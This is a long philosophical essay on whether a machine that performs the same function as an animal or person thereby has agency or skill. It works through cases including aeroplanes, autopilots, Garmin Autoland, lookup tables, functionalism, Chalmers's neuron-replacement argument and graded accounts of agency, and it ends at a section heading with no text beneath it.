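# Whether Functional Equivalence Implies Agency or Skill in Artificial Systems

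## What is being claimed when a machine does what an animal does?

Two systems are functionally equivalent when they do the same thing, whatever they are made of. An aeroplane and a bird differ in material, build and origin, but they are functionally equivalent in that both fly. An artificial pump is equivalent to a heart when it drives blood round a body, and a pocket calculator is equivalent to a clerk when it produces the same sums.

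Philosophers of mind and action ask whether such an equivalence also implies agency or skill. Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely undergo or cause events. Skill is an ability, normally gained by practice, to do something well and flexibly across varied conditions. A goose that crosses the North Sea in a crosswind seems to have both, but it is much less clear whether the airliner above it has either. The same doubt applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which now play chess, drive taxis and write programs, tasks that people perform by acting and often with skill.

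### The inference and its missing premise

People who move from "it does what we do" to "it is an agent, as we are" rarely write the argument out. For flight it goes like this:

- A bird flies by its own agency and skill.
- An aeroplane also flies.
- Therefore an aeroplane has agency and skill.

The conclusion does not follow, because the statement about the bird concerns how its flight comes about, while the statement about the aeroplane is only that it flies. Both could be true in a world where no aeroplane had any agency. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, imagines a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building, lodged in a mosaic and happened to cast a shadow that marks the hours. Local people have told the time by it for centuries. A watchman who calls the hours does so by agency and with some skill, but nobody would credit the stone with either, even though it also indicates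 the hours.

The argument needs another premise to be valid. This could be "whatever flies has agency and skill", or a more careful version that specifies a way of flying. Such a claim is called a bridge premise because it connects performing a function to having agency or skill. Once it is added, the dispute is about whether it is true. The simple version is false, because a paper dart flies but has neither agency nor skill.

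The best-known bridge premise is that whatever passes the Turing test can think. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge converses by text with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, points out that three statements cannot all be true: the bridge premise, that current language models (programs that generate text by predicting what comes next) pass the test, and that those models do not think. Anyone who is sure of the last two must give up the premise. Rapaport holds that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. That may be enough for his main concern, the social questions about trusting a chatbot's output, but it is a poor guide to agency, because people see agency very readily. As the Stanford Encyclopedia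 of Philosophy's *Agency* notes, we tend to explain even the interactions of animated objects by desires and beliefs.

An argument for machine agency that lacks a bridge premise is invalid, but its conclusion may still be true. A critic who argues that a machine cannot be an agent because its mechanism differs from an animal's also relies on a bridge premise. The critic assumes that agency requires the animal's mechanism, and that assumption needs a defence just as much.

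### Two senses of "function"

Some of the inference's appeal comes from the word "function", which philosophers of biology use in two senses.

In one sense, a function is a causal contribution that a part makes to a larger system. On Cummins's account, a part has the function of doing something if it can do it in that system and this ability helps explain some capacity of the whole system. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise doesn't help explain transport, so "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong. Functions in this sense are always relative to the capacity one wants to explain.

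In the other sense, a function is the effect for which a trait was selected. *Rethinking Biological Functions* again uses the heart as its example. Pumping is the heart's function because, in the past, animals whose hearts pumped well had an advantage. For artefacts, design takes the place of natural selection. The two senses usually pick out the same function, but not always. The stone in the mosaic contributes to local timekeeping, though nobody put it there for that purpose. The purpose of a safety catch is to prevent accidents, even if it is too badly designed to prevent any.

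A heart has a function in both senses, but it is not an agent, since it does not act, let alone practise. Surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with artificial pumps fitted into their circulation, so the heart has what Cummins calls a functional equivalent, and the pump is not an agent either. Performing a function, in either sense, therefore cannot be what makes something an agent.

Saying that an aeroplane performs "the function of a bird" is also odd. On Cummins's account, parts have functions, and a whole organism has one only when it is treated as part of something larger, such as a hive or an ecosystem. The function of a wing is to provide lift. Flying is something the whole bird does, and the candidate for agency is the whole bird. An aeroplane, however, does have a function as a whole, because an airline uses it to carry people.

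### Four grades of equivalence

"Does the same thing" is also vague about how much must be the same. Two systems may share a result, an input–output mapping, a procedure or a causal organisation. Arithmetic shows these differences more clearly than flight does.

Suppose the task is to multiply any two whole numbers from 0 to 999. One device has a table of the products of all one million possible pairs. To find 347 × 268, it joins the digits into the address 347268 and prints the number stored there, 92,996, without doing any multiplication. Another device uses long multiplication. It works out 347 × 8 = 2,776, 347 × 60 = 20,820 and 347 × 200 = 69,400, then adds the three results to get 92,996.

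Two systems produce the same result when they agree on a particular outcome. A broken calculator stuck at 92,996 does this for this one calculation. Two systems have the same input–output mapping when they agree on every permitted input, as the table and the long multiplier do for all one million inputs.

The machine and the animal do not share a procedure. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* uses a standard distinction in cognitive science between the mapping from inputs to outputs and the algorithm that computes it. Two systems can have the same mapping but use different algorithms. An archived exchange on the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, calls a match in input and output "weak equivalence" and a match in the program itself "strong equivalence". Pylyshyn, who held that cognition is computation, required a model of the mind to achieve strong equivalence.

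One can often detect a difference in procedure without looking inside a system. If numbers up to 9,999 are allowed, the table must grow to 100 million entries, while long multiplication needs only one more row of working. Damage can also reveal the difference. Corrupting one entry of the table makes one product wrong, while making the long multiplier treat 7 × 8 as 54 spoils every product that uses that step, which is 143,966 of the million. So two systems that agree on every answer today may behave very differently when the task grows or a part fails.

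Causal organisation is a stricter standard still. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines it by a system's components, their possible states, and the rules that determine the system's outputs and how each component's state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components. Two systems are organisationally equivalent when their parts correspond and affect one another in the same pattern. A clerk with a pencil and an electronic chip may both carry out long multiplication step by step, but the clerk has no parts that correspond to the chip's individual switches. If every switch in the chip were replaced with a slower mechanical one that responded in the same way to its neighbours, the organisation would stay the same. Anyone who claims that two systems are organisationally equivalent has to specify the level of detail, because any system has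 an organisation at many levels. A very coarse description could treat a brain as two interacting hemispheres, which would leave out nearly everything of interest.

Whether a computer program could match a brain in this strict way is disputed. Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, holds that the right program, once running, would have the same causal organisation as the brain it models. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

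A bird and an aeroplane both fly, but they do not share an input–output mapping, since they respond differently to the same gust, or an internal organisation. For flight this hardly matters. Chalmers points out that an aeroplane moved to the ground is no longer flying, even if the causal pattern among its parts stays intact, because flight depends on being in the air. The strictest equivalence, in internal organisation, therefore does not guarantee even the loosest, in outcome. Chalmers argues that most mental properties, by contrast, are present wherever the right causal organisation is. If that is correct, the plane and the bird are a rather misleading model for questions about minds, because they match in outcome but differ in causal organisation, on which minds would depend.

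### Who flies an airliner?

The verb "to fly" is also ambiguous. Several things in an airliner can be said to fly, but not in the same sense.

The airframe flies in the sense that air holds it up as it moves along. A kite does this, and so does a glider with nobody aboard. Here "flies" names a result. The pilot flies in another sense, in which the verb takes an object: the pilot flies the aircraft. An FAA working group (2016), advising the US Federal Aviation Administration, defined manual flight operations as managing the flight path through manual control of pitch, bank, yaw or thrust. This is an action, and one can do it carefully, deliberately or badly. Nobody can sensibly call a kite careless. (Passengers "fly to New York" in yet another sense, which requires no more of them than a ticket.)

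It is harder to say whether an autopilot flies. According to the FAA's handbook chapter on autopilots, it can hold an altitude, climb or descend to a new one, turn to a heading, follow a programmed route and fly an approach to a runway, while the pilot must remain vigilant and check that it does what it should. The FAA is therefore willing to call the autopilot's work "flying". Elsewhere, it uses the word differently. An FAA notice contrasts crews who "manually fly the aircraft" with crews who monitor the autopilot, and FAA training recommendations record that the industry long called the monitoring pilot the "Pilot Not Flying". More recent guidance largely avoids the problem. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the FAA now uses the term "flight path management" for controlling where the aeroplane goes, whether by hand or by automation.

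An incident in December 2025 shows how far the roles can separate. Garmin's Autoland is designed to land an aircraft when its pilot no longer can. According to The Air Current, a pilot or passenger can start it with one button, and it starts automatically in some conditions, such as after a long emergency descent. On 20 December, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure and the system engaged. Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious and, because flying conditions were complex, chose to monitor the system instead of disengaging it. The aircraft landed safely.

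Autoland moved the King Air's controls. The pilots decided to let it, and could have decided otherwise. Garmin's engineers had decided in advance when it would engage and what it would then do. If flying an aircraft means operating its controls so that it arrives somewhere, then Autoland flew the King Air. But the meaning of "fly" doesn't settle the original question about agency, which is whether Autoland acted or whether the landing was an event that the engineers arranged and the pilots permitted.

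All this suggests that the usual comparison between a bird and an aircraft is mismatched. A bird provides its own lift, power and steering, and chooses its own destination. In an airliner, these functions are divided among the wings, engines, autopilot, crew and the company that sets the timetable. The bird's counterpart is closer to the aircraft together with the people who operate it, and that combination contains agents.

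### What the remark about flapping shows

People discussing machine intelligence often point out that aeroplanes fly well without flapping their wings. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, uses this to argue that AI systems need not think as humans do to perform well. Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, analyses the comparison more carefully and finds two ways to make sense of the statement that planes fly. One is that we have merely stretched the word, as we do for spaceships. The other is that we have learned that the physics of flight is the same for birds and planes, and that flapping, which once looked essential, is not. Rapaport thinks the second reading is right for planes, and that the same may prove true of "think".

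The remark refutes the argument that a machine cannot perform a function unless it does so the way an animal does. It also shows that people can be wrong about which features of a familiar activity are essential, a mistake that critics of machine agency could also make.

The example of flight does not show that agency is one of the accidental features. The Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings, but it still needed a pilot. Early aeroplanes replaced the bird's wings and muscles, while a person took over the steering. The history of aviation up to the autopilot is therefore no evidence that one can remove the agent and still fly. Even a fully automatic flight would show only that flying does not need an agent aboard, which would be a reason not to infer from a machine's flying that it has agency.

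Rapaport's other example, the word "computer", has a similar lesson. Before electronic machines, it usually meant a person who calculated for a living. It now refers almost exclusively to machines, because speakers came to define it by the work rather than by who did it. Nobody had to decide whether machines had the human computer's agency before calling them computers.

In his 1984 address *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. This is reasonable as a comment on verbs, since it makes no difference whether English speakers say that submarines swim. But it does matter whether something aboard is steering, and what it will do if the chart is wrong about the seabed. Banerjee also concedes that the flight analogy may mislead, because intelligence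 is more closely tied to goals, values and contexts than flight is.

### Agency, skill, choice and learning

Definitions of agency range from the trivial to the very demanding. In the broadest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything that causes a change acts on something, so agency is nearly everywhere. Aeroplanes and rain are agents in this sense. Philosophers more often mean the capacity for intentional action, which on the standard theory is behaviour caused in the right way by desires, beliefs and intentions. Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that starting from this definition makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms. The least demanding of these is minimal agency, which involves no reflection, language or long-term plans.

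Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. They list seven capacities: to represent one's surroundings and possible behaviours, to have goals, to attach expected values to behaviours, to decide, to plan, to learn from mistaken expectations, and to do all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room both rank low on these dimensions, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent. Programs that only recognise digits or objects in images do not usually count as agents, since they take no action beyond predicting and categorising.

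*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion, that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. This is a more promising bridge premise than "whatever flies is an agent" because it specifies something that must happen inside the system. An autopilot that only corrects its height when the altimeter reading drifts has a target and a measurement, and so has a little of what Chai and Railton list. But it has no model of what would happen if it acted differently, so by the stricter criterion it is not an agent at all.

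Skill differs from habit, which is a learned routine that repeats much the same behaviour in a narrow range of conditions. It also differs from mere success, as the stuck calculator shows. People need practice to keep a skill. The FAA working group cites a NASA study concluding that pilots' cognitive skills, such as navigation and recognising failures, erode quickly without it.

Choice is the selection of one option among several that are open to the system, but an option can be "open" in two senses. The autopilot could have pitched the nose down in the sense that it would have done so if the altimeter had read higher. But given the actual reading and its settings, it could do only one thing. An account of choice has to state which sense of "open" it uses.

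Many current machines acquired their abilities through training, whereas engineers once had to write out every rule. In supervised learning, someone supplies the correct output for each input, such as the right digit for each image of a handwritten digit, and the system adjusts until its own outputs match. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow, without being given the correct action. AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton discuss, reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Such training produces a policy, a rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. In principle, an engineer could write the same policy by hand, and the resulting system would make the same move as the trained one in every position without having learned to play.

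## Does functionalism make a functional equivalent an agent?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour. It makes no difference, on this view, whether the state is in a brain or a circuit. Functionalism therefore offers a bridge premise for machine agency, because philosophers usually explain action by mental states. The argument goes as follows:

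1. A belief, desire or intention is whatever state plays a certain causal role.
2. Behaviour is an action if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way.
3. Suppose a machine has states that play the same roles as a person's beliefs, desires and intentions.
4. Then the machine has beliefs, desires and intentions (from 1 and 3).
5. Suppose also that these states cause the machine's behaviour in the way they cause the person's.
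6. Then the machine acts, so it is an agent (from 2, 4 and 5).

Steps 1 and 2 are general claims about minds and actions. Steps 3 and 5 are about a particular machine, and nobody can establish them just by watching it succeed at a task.

### Mental states as causal roles

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed functionalism as an empirical hypothesis about pain. He suggested that pain is a state of the whole organism, while the rival hypothesis was that it is a physical and chemical state of the brain. The organism's states can be described with a "machine table", which gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. On this hypothesis, only some tables describe a creature that feels pain. Putnam expected such a creature to have something like a preference ordering, some ability to learn from experience,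 and sensors that normally signal damage.

A very small machine shows how a role can define a state. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, describes one that receives a series of 1s and announces after each whether the total so far is odd or even. It has two states:

- In S1, a 1 makes it say "Odd" and go into S2.
- In S2, a 1 makes it say "Even" and go back to S1.

If the machine starts in S1 and receives three 1s, it outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd". S1 is nothing more than its place in this pattern. In full, a machine is in S1 when it has two states, P and Q, such that a 1 received in P produces "Odd" and leads to Q, a 1 received in Q produces "Even" and leads to P, and the machine is in P. The definition includes an input, two outputs and another state, but no gears or transistors, so a mechanical machine and an electronic one can both be in S1.

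S1 and S2 are defined in terms of each other. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to explain why this isn't circular. A detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and describes what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names, but they can work out who X is by finding the three people who fit the whole story. If these are Plum, Peacock and Mustard, then X is Plum. Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, made up of platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another. If T[t] is the theory and t stands for its mental terms, replacing those terms with variables gives T[x]. The mental terms then name whichever states make T[x] true.

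Lewis and Putnam disagree about what pain is. Lewis argued in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) that pain is whatever state occupies pain's role, just as, for a certain kind of bicycle lock, being unlocked is having its slotted discs aligned. In people, that state is presumably neural. Putnam identifies pain with the functional state itself. The disagreement makes little difference to machine agency, because on both views a robot with a state in the right role is in pain, and the same applies to wanting or intending something.

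### Actions as behaviour with the right causes

The claim that actions are behaviour with mental causes comes mainly from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Before his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of the kneeling. Davidson persuaded most of the field that such explanations do name causes.

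On Davidson's account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and a belief that the action will serve it. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* discuss a man who unknowingly alerts a burglar by turning on a light. He moved his finger only once, but because of what he believed and wanted, he turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally.

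The phrase "in the right way" is needed because the right mental states can cause the right movement by accident. Suppose a pilot wants to descend and believes that pushing the control column forward will do it. The thought makes him so nervous that his arm jerks and pushes it forward. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not act. Philosophers have not agreed on a general rule that excludes such cases. The functionalist does not need one here, because if a person's movements are caused in the right way, those of a machine with the same causal pattern will be too, unless the right way depends on what the system is made of.

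Davidson would not have welcomed this use of the theory. *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (Notes from the Wired, 2025) summarises a later paper of his as holding that belief and desire require language and communication, which would rule out geese as well as autopilots. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) also concludes that no current artificial system acts in Davidson's sense, because the representations in such systems come from developers or users and do not emerge within the system. But functionalism, as stated in step 1, sets no condition on where a state came from. Longin's conclusion depends on adding such a condition, and without it the same causal theory could count a machine as an agent.

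### How much equivalence the argument needs

Under functionalism, producing the same result as an agent is not enough to make a system an agent. Suppose engineers record every movement a pilot makes during a landing, and motors later repeat them in an identical aircraft in identical wind. The second aircraft lands as well as the first. But if the wind had changed, the motors would have made the same movements and probably crashed the aircraft, because no state in the recorder plays the role of the pilot's belief about the wind.

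Block makes the same point with a bucket of water. Someone shouts "one" at it twice, then pairs its physical condition at each moment with a state of the odd–even machine, and the heat it gives off with "Odd" or "Even". Anyone can make such pairings afterward, but the bucket doesn't have those states, because a system has them only if it would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received.

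Even the same input–output mapping may not be enough. A device that works out 347 × 8 by long multiplication gets 56 from 7 × 8, writes 6 and carries 5. The carried 5 is a state with a causal role, since 7 × 8 produces it and it changes the next step's result from 32 to 37. A device that looks up stored products gives the same answers but has no state with that role. If a belief is also a state with a particular causal role, two systems could behave identically even though only one of them has the belief.

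Pelczar disagrees in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, identifying cognitive properties with input–output properties measured at the boundary of the brain, where sensory neurons receive signals from the body and motor neurons send them out. On this view, the wiring in between is irrelevant. Pelczar acknowledges that this is a minority view. It implies that a vast look-up table in place of a brain would have beliefs, a case Block devised as a counterexample. If Pelczar is right, a machine could be an agent without organisational equivalence, but it would still need far more than most machines have. Pelczar's standard covers every pattern of sensory signals and every movement, and an autopilot matches a pilot on only a few tasks.

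Lewis's version requires a match in organisation only at the level of mental states. The machine's states must have the causal connections to one another, to stimuli and to behaviour that everyday psychology describes, but nothing in the machine has to correspond to single neurons. The fit need not be perfect either. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 but it was 11:37, the story is strictly false, but everyone still knows who Y is. Lewis calls this a near-realisation. A machine's states could therefore count as beliefs if they behave roughly as beliefs do, though Lewis doesn't say how close the match must be.

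Two systems can have the same organisation and still produce different outcomes, as with the aeroplane moved to the ground. Chalmers makes a similar exception for knowledge, because someone can know that the runway is clear only if it is clear. If engineers copied a pilot's whole organisation into a computer and connected it to a simulated cockpit, the copy would, on the functionalist view, intend to land and give suitable commands, but no aircraft would land. This is not much of an objection to calling the copy an agent, since a human pilot in a simulator also acts.

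### How finely must one describe the roles?

Functionalists often appeal to multiple realisation, the claim that different physical states can play the same mental role. Putnam argued that anyone who identifies hunger with a physical-chemical state of the brain has to find a single such state that occurs in both hungry mammals and hungry octopuses. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one psychological state has different physical counterparts in the two animals, which would be enough to refute the theory that psychological states are brain states. He conceded that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals.

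William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that this kind of comparison mixes two levels of detail. It describes hunger coarsely enough for a person and an octopus to share it, but describes their brains finely enough for them to differ. An octopus's hunger also differs from a person's when described in detail, and brains have much in common when described more coarsely. Neuroscientists regularly identify the same areas in different species. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro raise a related objection that a difference in material counts only if it changes how the job gets done. For example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way.

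These objections weaken the general expectation that nature and engineering will keep producing the same mental states in different ways. They don't show that a machine cannot have beliefs, and Polger and Shapiro's point somewhat supports the case for an exact silicon copy, which would do the same job in the same way. Somebody who thinks a given program has intentions needs evidence about that program.

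Functional roles can also be defined in too much detail. Block describes two people who stub their toes, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". If every difference in response counts, their pains have different roles. Their desires to avoid pain then differ too, as do the beliefs that interact with those desires, until the two people share almost no mental states, which is absurd. A functionalist therefore has to leave some detail out of the roles, but leaving out too much makes them too easy to satisfy. If a desire is any state that is caused by a shortage and leads to behaviour that corrects it, a thermostat has desires.

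How detailed the functional roles should be depends partly on which theory supplies them. Block distinguishes functionalists who take the roles from common sense, as Lewis does, from those who take them from scientific psychology. The scientific roles could include many details of how human memory and attention work. A machine that reasons well by other means might not fill those roles, but it would have a better chance of filling the common-sense ones. Either choice is defensible if applied consistently. It would be a mistake to define belief loosely enough for a machine to qualify, then assume that the machine's beliefs do everything a person's do.

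### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The replacement argument in Chalmers's 1995 paper avoids the question of level by preserving nearly all of a person's functional organisation. It compares the person with a silicon copy that has the same organisation in enough detail to fix all the person's behavioural dispositions, probably down to single neurons. Chalmers wants to show that the copy would have the same conscious experiences as the person.

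Suppose the copy had no experience. In principle, surgeons could turn the person into the copy gradually, replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to its neighbours in exactly the same way, until no neurons were left. The person's behaviour would never change, because each chip would do what its neuron did. But the person would start with rich experience and end with none, so the experience must disappear somewhere along the way.

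If experience vanished all at once, swapping a single neuron, or perhaps a few molecules in one, would switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has such a jump in it. To consider whether experience could fade instead, he imagines Joe, who is about halfway through the series, watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, and on a functional account of judgement he judges that they are, but he experiences something like a tepid pink. Joe would be perfectly rational yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience is as vivid as ever. If so, experience does not fade, and the complete copy has it too.

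Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument and accepts that an opponent could simply believe in beings like Joe. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), doubts that it can persuade the people it is meant for. Anyone who suspects that silicon cannot support consciousness has no reason to trust a partly silicon person's report that nothing has changed. The argument is also limited in scope. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that its conclusion could be true even if no system without neurons is conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent any other material from realising the required organisation.

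To see whether the argument carries over to agency, suppose that the person is a pilot flying an approach while the surgeons work. A functionalist can say that she still acts at the end without considering the intermediate stages. Chalmers distinguishes experience from states defined by their causal roles, such as belief and perception, and holds that any copy of the organisation has these states because it has the same causal roles. If acting requires only beliefs, desires and the right causal links to movement, the copy acts.

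So the replacement argument is useful only against people who think that agency requires more than the right functional organization. It directly challenges the view that agency requires consciousness, but it is much weaker against the view that agency requires being alive or having goals with the right origin. Joe's case is so odd because rational people are normally right about their own present experience. They have no similar authority about their biology or the history of their goals. A person can lose their citizenship through a change in the law without feeling any different. If agency depended on metabolism, the pilot might also lose it without feeling any different, and go on sincerely claiming to fly the aircraft. That would be strange, but Chalmers's argument does not rule it out.

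John Searle imagined a variation on this case that bears more directly on agency. A patient goes blind as silicon chips replace their neurons and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. The patient still has experiences and wishes but has lost control of what they do. Chalmers replies that no process in the brain could correspond to the new wish to cry out, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did. This reply seems good, and it assumes only that beliefs and desires must correspond to something in how a system works. It therefore supports the case for the copy's agency even if the argument about fading experience fails.

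But all this concerns an exact copy of a person, which nobody has built. Engineers did not make the autopilot by replacing a pilot's neurons, and Chalmers's principle does not apply to a machine that lacks the original's organisation.

### Defining agency by function directly

Other accounts define agency by what a system can do, without comparing it to a human mind. The most permissive is Daniel Dennett's. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, which Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance". Someone playing against a chess program, for instance, benefits from assuming that it wants to capture the queen and knows how the knight moves, even if they know nothing about its code.

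If this is all that agency requires, matching behaviour across many situations is enough, and a look-up table could be an agent. One might object that whether something is an agent then depends only on the observer, since an engineer with unlimited time could predict every move from the code. Dung replies in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the intentional stance picks out real patterns in the behaviour, which the engineer would miss by looking only at the code. But Dung also thinks that this gives only a minimal kind of goal-directedness, and that agency involves much more.

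#### Three criteria and an octopus's arm

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a much-discussed definition of an artificial agent in 2004. Figà-Talamanca sets out its three criteria in *From AI to Octopi and Back*. An agent must be interactive, meaning it and its environment affect each other; autonomous, meaning it can operate on its own initiative and not only in reaction to events; and adaptive, meaning it learns from earlier interactions and adjusts what it does. A self-driving car's navigation system that learns of an obstacle and reroutes without asking the driver would meet all three. The definition does not require consciousness, free will or human-like intentions.

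Figà-Talamanca objects that an octopus's arm also meets the criteria. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. An arm can tell food from other objects by touch and taste, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the arm's own nerves, not the brain, determine where it must bend to bring the food to the mouth. So the arm is interactive and autonomous, and it is adaptive if, as researchers suspect, it stores movement patterns that the octopus has learned. Yet it seems wrong to call the arm an agent. If a severed arm made the same movement, nobody could say whether it was fetching, inspecting or twitching.

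Figà-Talamanca concludes that an agent needs "functional unity", meaning that it generates and pursues its own goals. The octopus as a whole does this, but neither its arm nor its brain does so alone. Current AI systems don't either, because their goals come from designers and users. On this view, the navigation system is "driving" only as part of something the car's user has set out to do.

The severed octopus arm is a good test for any list of criteria, but it may not clearly meet Floridi and Sanders's. Figà-Talamanca reports that the octopus keeps what it learns from touch and taste in its central brain, and the evidence that the arm itself stores learned movements is indirect. If the arm doesn't learn, it isn't adaptive, and Floridi and Sanders can exclude it without a fourth criterion. The objection also moves between the claim that we cannot tell what the severed arm is doing and the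 claim that it has no goals of its own. Only the second bears on the definition of an agent, because the first is about observers.

It is also unclear how much it matters that a system's goal comes from someone else. A human taxi driver gets the destination from the passenger, just as a driverless taxi does. Figà-Talamanca discusses the similar case of sailors, whose work makes full sense only as part of running the ship, and replies that each sailor's action still looks intentional in isolation, whereas a compass's behaviour does not. That seems right about the compass, but it is less obvious for a car that brakes for a child and then finds another way round.

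#### Agency by degrees

Dung gives up the search for a single dividing line and describes agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is seeking certain states and maintaining them against disturbance. A pocket calculator has none, since there is no state that it keeps trying to bring about. At a higher level, the system works out the expected value of possible actions from what they would lead to, whereas a creature of habit has only learned which action tends to pay in which situation.
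- Autonomy is functioning without somebody else's intervention. A television waits for someone to switch it on, while a video-game character controlled by AI keeps acting by itself. Learning raises a system's autonomy because less of its behaviour then comes from the designer.
- Efficacy is affecting the world without help. A program that only advises a human has none, and one that acts under human supervision has a little.
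- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to steps that are useful only for what they make possible later. Dung credits reinforcement-learning systems with this, because their training rewards the total over time and not just the next move.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons. For Dung, it is enough that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. A belief must be sufficiently separate from any one motive. Someone who believes that it is raining can use this to stay dry or to decide not to water the garden.

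A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, so it may be impossible to say which of two systems is more of an agent. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lacks efficacy but is high on the other dimensions. If a machine is functionally equivalent to an animal in pursuing a goal, it has that part of the animal's agency, but the equivalence isn't evidence about the other dimensions.

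The seven capacities that Chai and Railton list overlap with Dung's dimensions, but Chai and Railton put more weight on how the capacities work together, and they call the set a "functional kind". A system that can represent its surroundings, attach values to possible actions and correct its expectations when they fail can pursue a goal as circumstances change, which none of these capacities would allow by itself. Chai and Railton place motion-sensitive light switches and single nerve cells, which merely start one of a fixed set of responses, at the bottom of their scale. They do not require an agent to set its own final goals, though they note that animals do.

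They also allow an organised group of agents to be an agent itself. Putnam's account of pain rules out the equivalent, because it says that a creature that feels pain cannot have parts that are themselves organised in the way pain requires. Putnam added this condition so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature that feels pain. A similar condition on agency would exclude an airliner together with its crew, which could well be an agent on Chai and Railton's account.

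#### Modelling what would happen

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) uses the phrase "functional kind" in a narrower sense. It looks for one essential property of agency that explains the others, and proposes that an agent must be able to model the outcomes of its possible actions. This definition can include both natural and artificial systems, but it is difficult to say what counts as such a counterfactual model.

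Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say a system has "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They divide the representation into three levels. At the lowest, a system holds only associations between things that occur together. At the second, it models interventions, as a driverless car does when it predicts how braking will change its speed. At the highest, it models counterfactuals in the strict sense, such as what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Miehling and colleagues credit humans with the highest level and the car with only the second.

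If an agent must be able to reason about strict counterfactuals, a driverless car with only the middle grade isn't an agent, and perhaps many animals aren't either. If an agent only has to predict the results of its available actions, the car qualifies. This weaker requirement seems better for minimal agency, since a creature can choose well between two paths without being able to regret the one it took.

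Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt. If the heating began to affect the room differently, the thermostat would keep switching at the same temperatures. It also contains no model of how heating changes a room's temperature, since that relationship is only implicit in its design. An autopilot with fixed control rules fails for the same reasons.

The table below applies each account to a thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner and an autopilot. The vacuum cleaner is Chai and Railton's example, which learns a map of the room and starts itself to check for dust. The autopilot holds an altitude and follows a route the pilot has entered, using control rules that do not change in flight. Chai and Railton give their own verdict on the vacuum cleaner, and Miehling and colleagues give theirs on the thermostat. The other entries come from applying each account's stated conditions,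 and some are debatable.

| Account | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism with the causal theory of action | No: its temperature reading serves only one aim | Doubtful: its map is a little like a belief, but serves few aims | Doubtful: several modes use its altitude reading, but it does not weigh aims against one another |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Barely: "it wants 20°C" adds little to a description of the switch | Yes, where ascribing goals helps to predict it | Yes, in the same weak sense |
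| Floridi and Sanders's three criteria | No: it does not learn | Yes, if learning the map counts as adapting | No: it does not learn |
| Figà-Talamanca's functional unity | No | No: its goals come from others | No: its goals come from others |
| Dung's five dimensions | A trace of goal-directedness and efficacy | Some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | Some goal-directedness; low efficacy, as a pilot supervises |
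| Chai and Railton's seven capacities | Hardly: it is close to the light switch | Yes, with a low profile | A little: it has a target and measurements, but does not learn |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | No | Only if it models the results of alternative moves | No |
| Miehling and colleagues' functional agency | No | Only if it predicts the results of its moves and adapts | No: its control rules do not adapt |

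## Can a functional equivalent lack the mind that agency needs?

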